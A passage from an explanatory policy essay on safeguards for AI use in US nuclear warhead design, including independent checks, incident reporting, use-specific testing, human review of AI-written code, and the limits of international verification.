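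Separately built checks deal with that problem better. A second team might use a different simulation, another company's AI model or no AI at all. Having several suppliers, as President Trump wants, would help. The extra cost looks reasonable beside the cost of mistakes. Replacing the faulty capacitors and waiting for the new ones cost at least $720 million. A thorough second check of a warhead programme might cost $10 million, an invented but plausible figure. At that price, it would pay for itself on average if it had a 1.4% chance of preventing a loss that size. NNSA's existing staff shortage limits such checks, and two teams trained on the same old test data will share some errors.

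The Federation proposes incident-reporting channels through which the government, AI companies and the laboratories would tell one another about failures. Suppose an agent has a rare fault that each of the three laboratories has a 10% chance of noticing in a year. The chance that at least one notices it is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If only one did, a reporting system would alert the other two, which would otherwise go on using the agent. The system works only if staff can report a mistake without harming their careers, and if managers can describe the fault to a company without giving away classified details. Both conditions are hard to meet, but the laboratories could try without waiting for a new law.

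The Federation also wants tests designed for each nuclear use, because participants described AI models as "spiky", or very good at some jobs and unexpectedly bad at others. It would test for false alarms, tampering and gradual changes in performance, and would test the engineer and the AI together. This is better than testing the model alone, because automation bias shows up only when people and software work together.

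Tests like these would conflict with the president's instructions. He asked defence and intelligence officials for standardised testing methods, while the Federation warns that general methods may not work for nuclear uses. He also wants new models available without delay. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so a laboratory that needed six months to test a model would always be a few versions behind. That might be too slow for a chatbot that searches old reports, but six months of testing is worthwhile for a warhead that will stay in the stockpile for thirty years.

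The Pentagon has adopted such rules while still letting its developers use AI. Under guidance that took effect on 8 September 2026, developers must treat AI-written code as "unverified input", have people review and approve any change that affects safety or security, and record which models and versions they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The guidance does not bind NNSA, which belongs to the Department of Energy, but NNSA could apply the same three requirements to designs and safety documents almost word for word. If someone later found a fault in a model, NNSA could use the records to identify which warhead parts the model had influenced.

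Public disclosure would make the other safeguards harder to abandon quietly. NNSA could publish which stages of design and production use AI, how many exceptions it has granted, and how many planted flaws its reviewers missed. It would have to withhold details that would point an adversary to a weakness in a particular warhead. But secrecy is a poor reason to withhold totals, especially since NNSA has already announced that Aires Tide was fifteen times cheaper.

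### Why foreign states could not check

Arms control treaties have usually limited things that inspectors can count, such as missiles and bombers. Software is harder to verify, because a laboratory could show an inspector a design process with no AI in it and switch the AI back on the same day. A convincing inspection would also require access to the files on how a warhead works, which no nuclear state would show a rival. Long notes that verification and openness are always sensitive subjects in weapon design.

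Even the simpler promise about use may be impossible to check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* points out that countries may have no way to verify human control over one another's weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, also stresses how hard it would be to verify international restrictions on AI, and recommends that countries manage the risks by imposing limits on themselves.

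Self-imposed limits are promising for warhead design because a country that checks its own warheads carefully finds its own flaws, and so gets most of the benefit whatever its rival does. Giving up missiles is different, because a country that does so while its rival secretly keeps them is worse off, so it needs inspections. The exception for design is delay, since Russia could take advantage if careful checking slowed American designers by two years. That would be a serious objection if only a new warhead could counter a new threat, but existing forces can counter most new threats.

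Governments could still tell each other what they do. Britain and the United States already share nuclear weapons information and could review each other's use of AI in some detail. Rivals could exchange much less, perhaps a description of how they test AI or a notice that they had found a dangerous fault in a widely used model. Governments could also add to their existing promises a commitment that a named person with independent evidence will certify every warhead. Outsiders could not verify this commitment, but a laboratory director could cite it when under pressure to accept an AI's conclusion.
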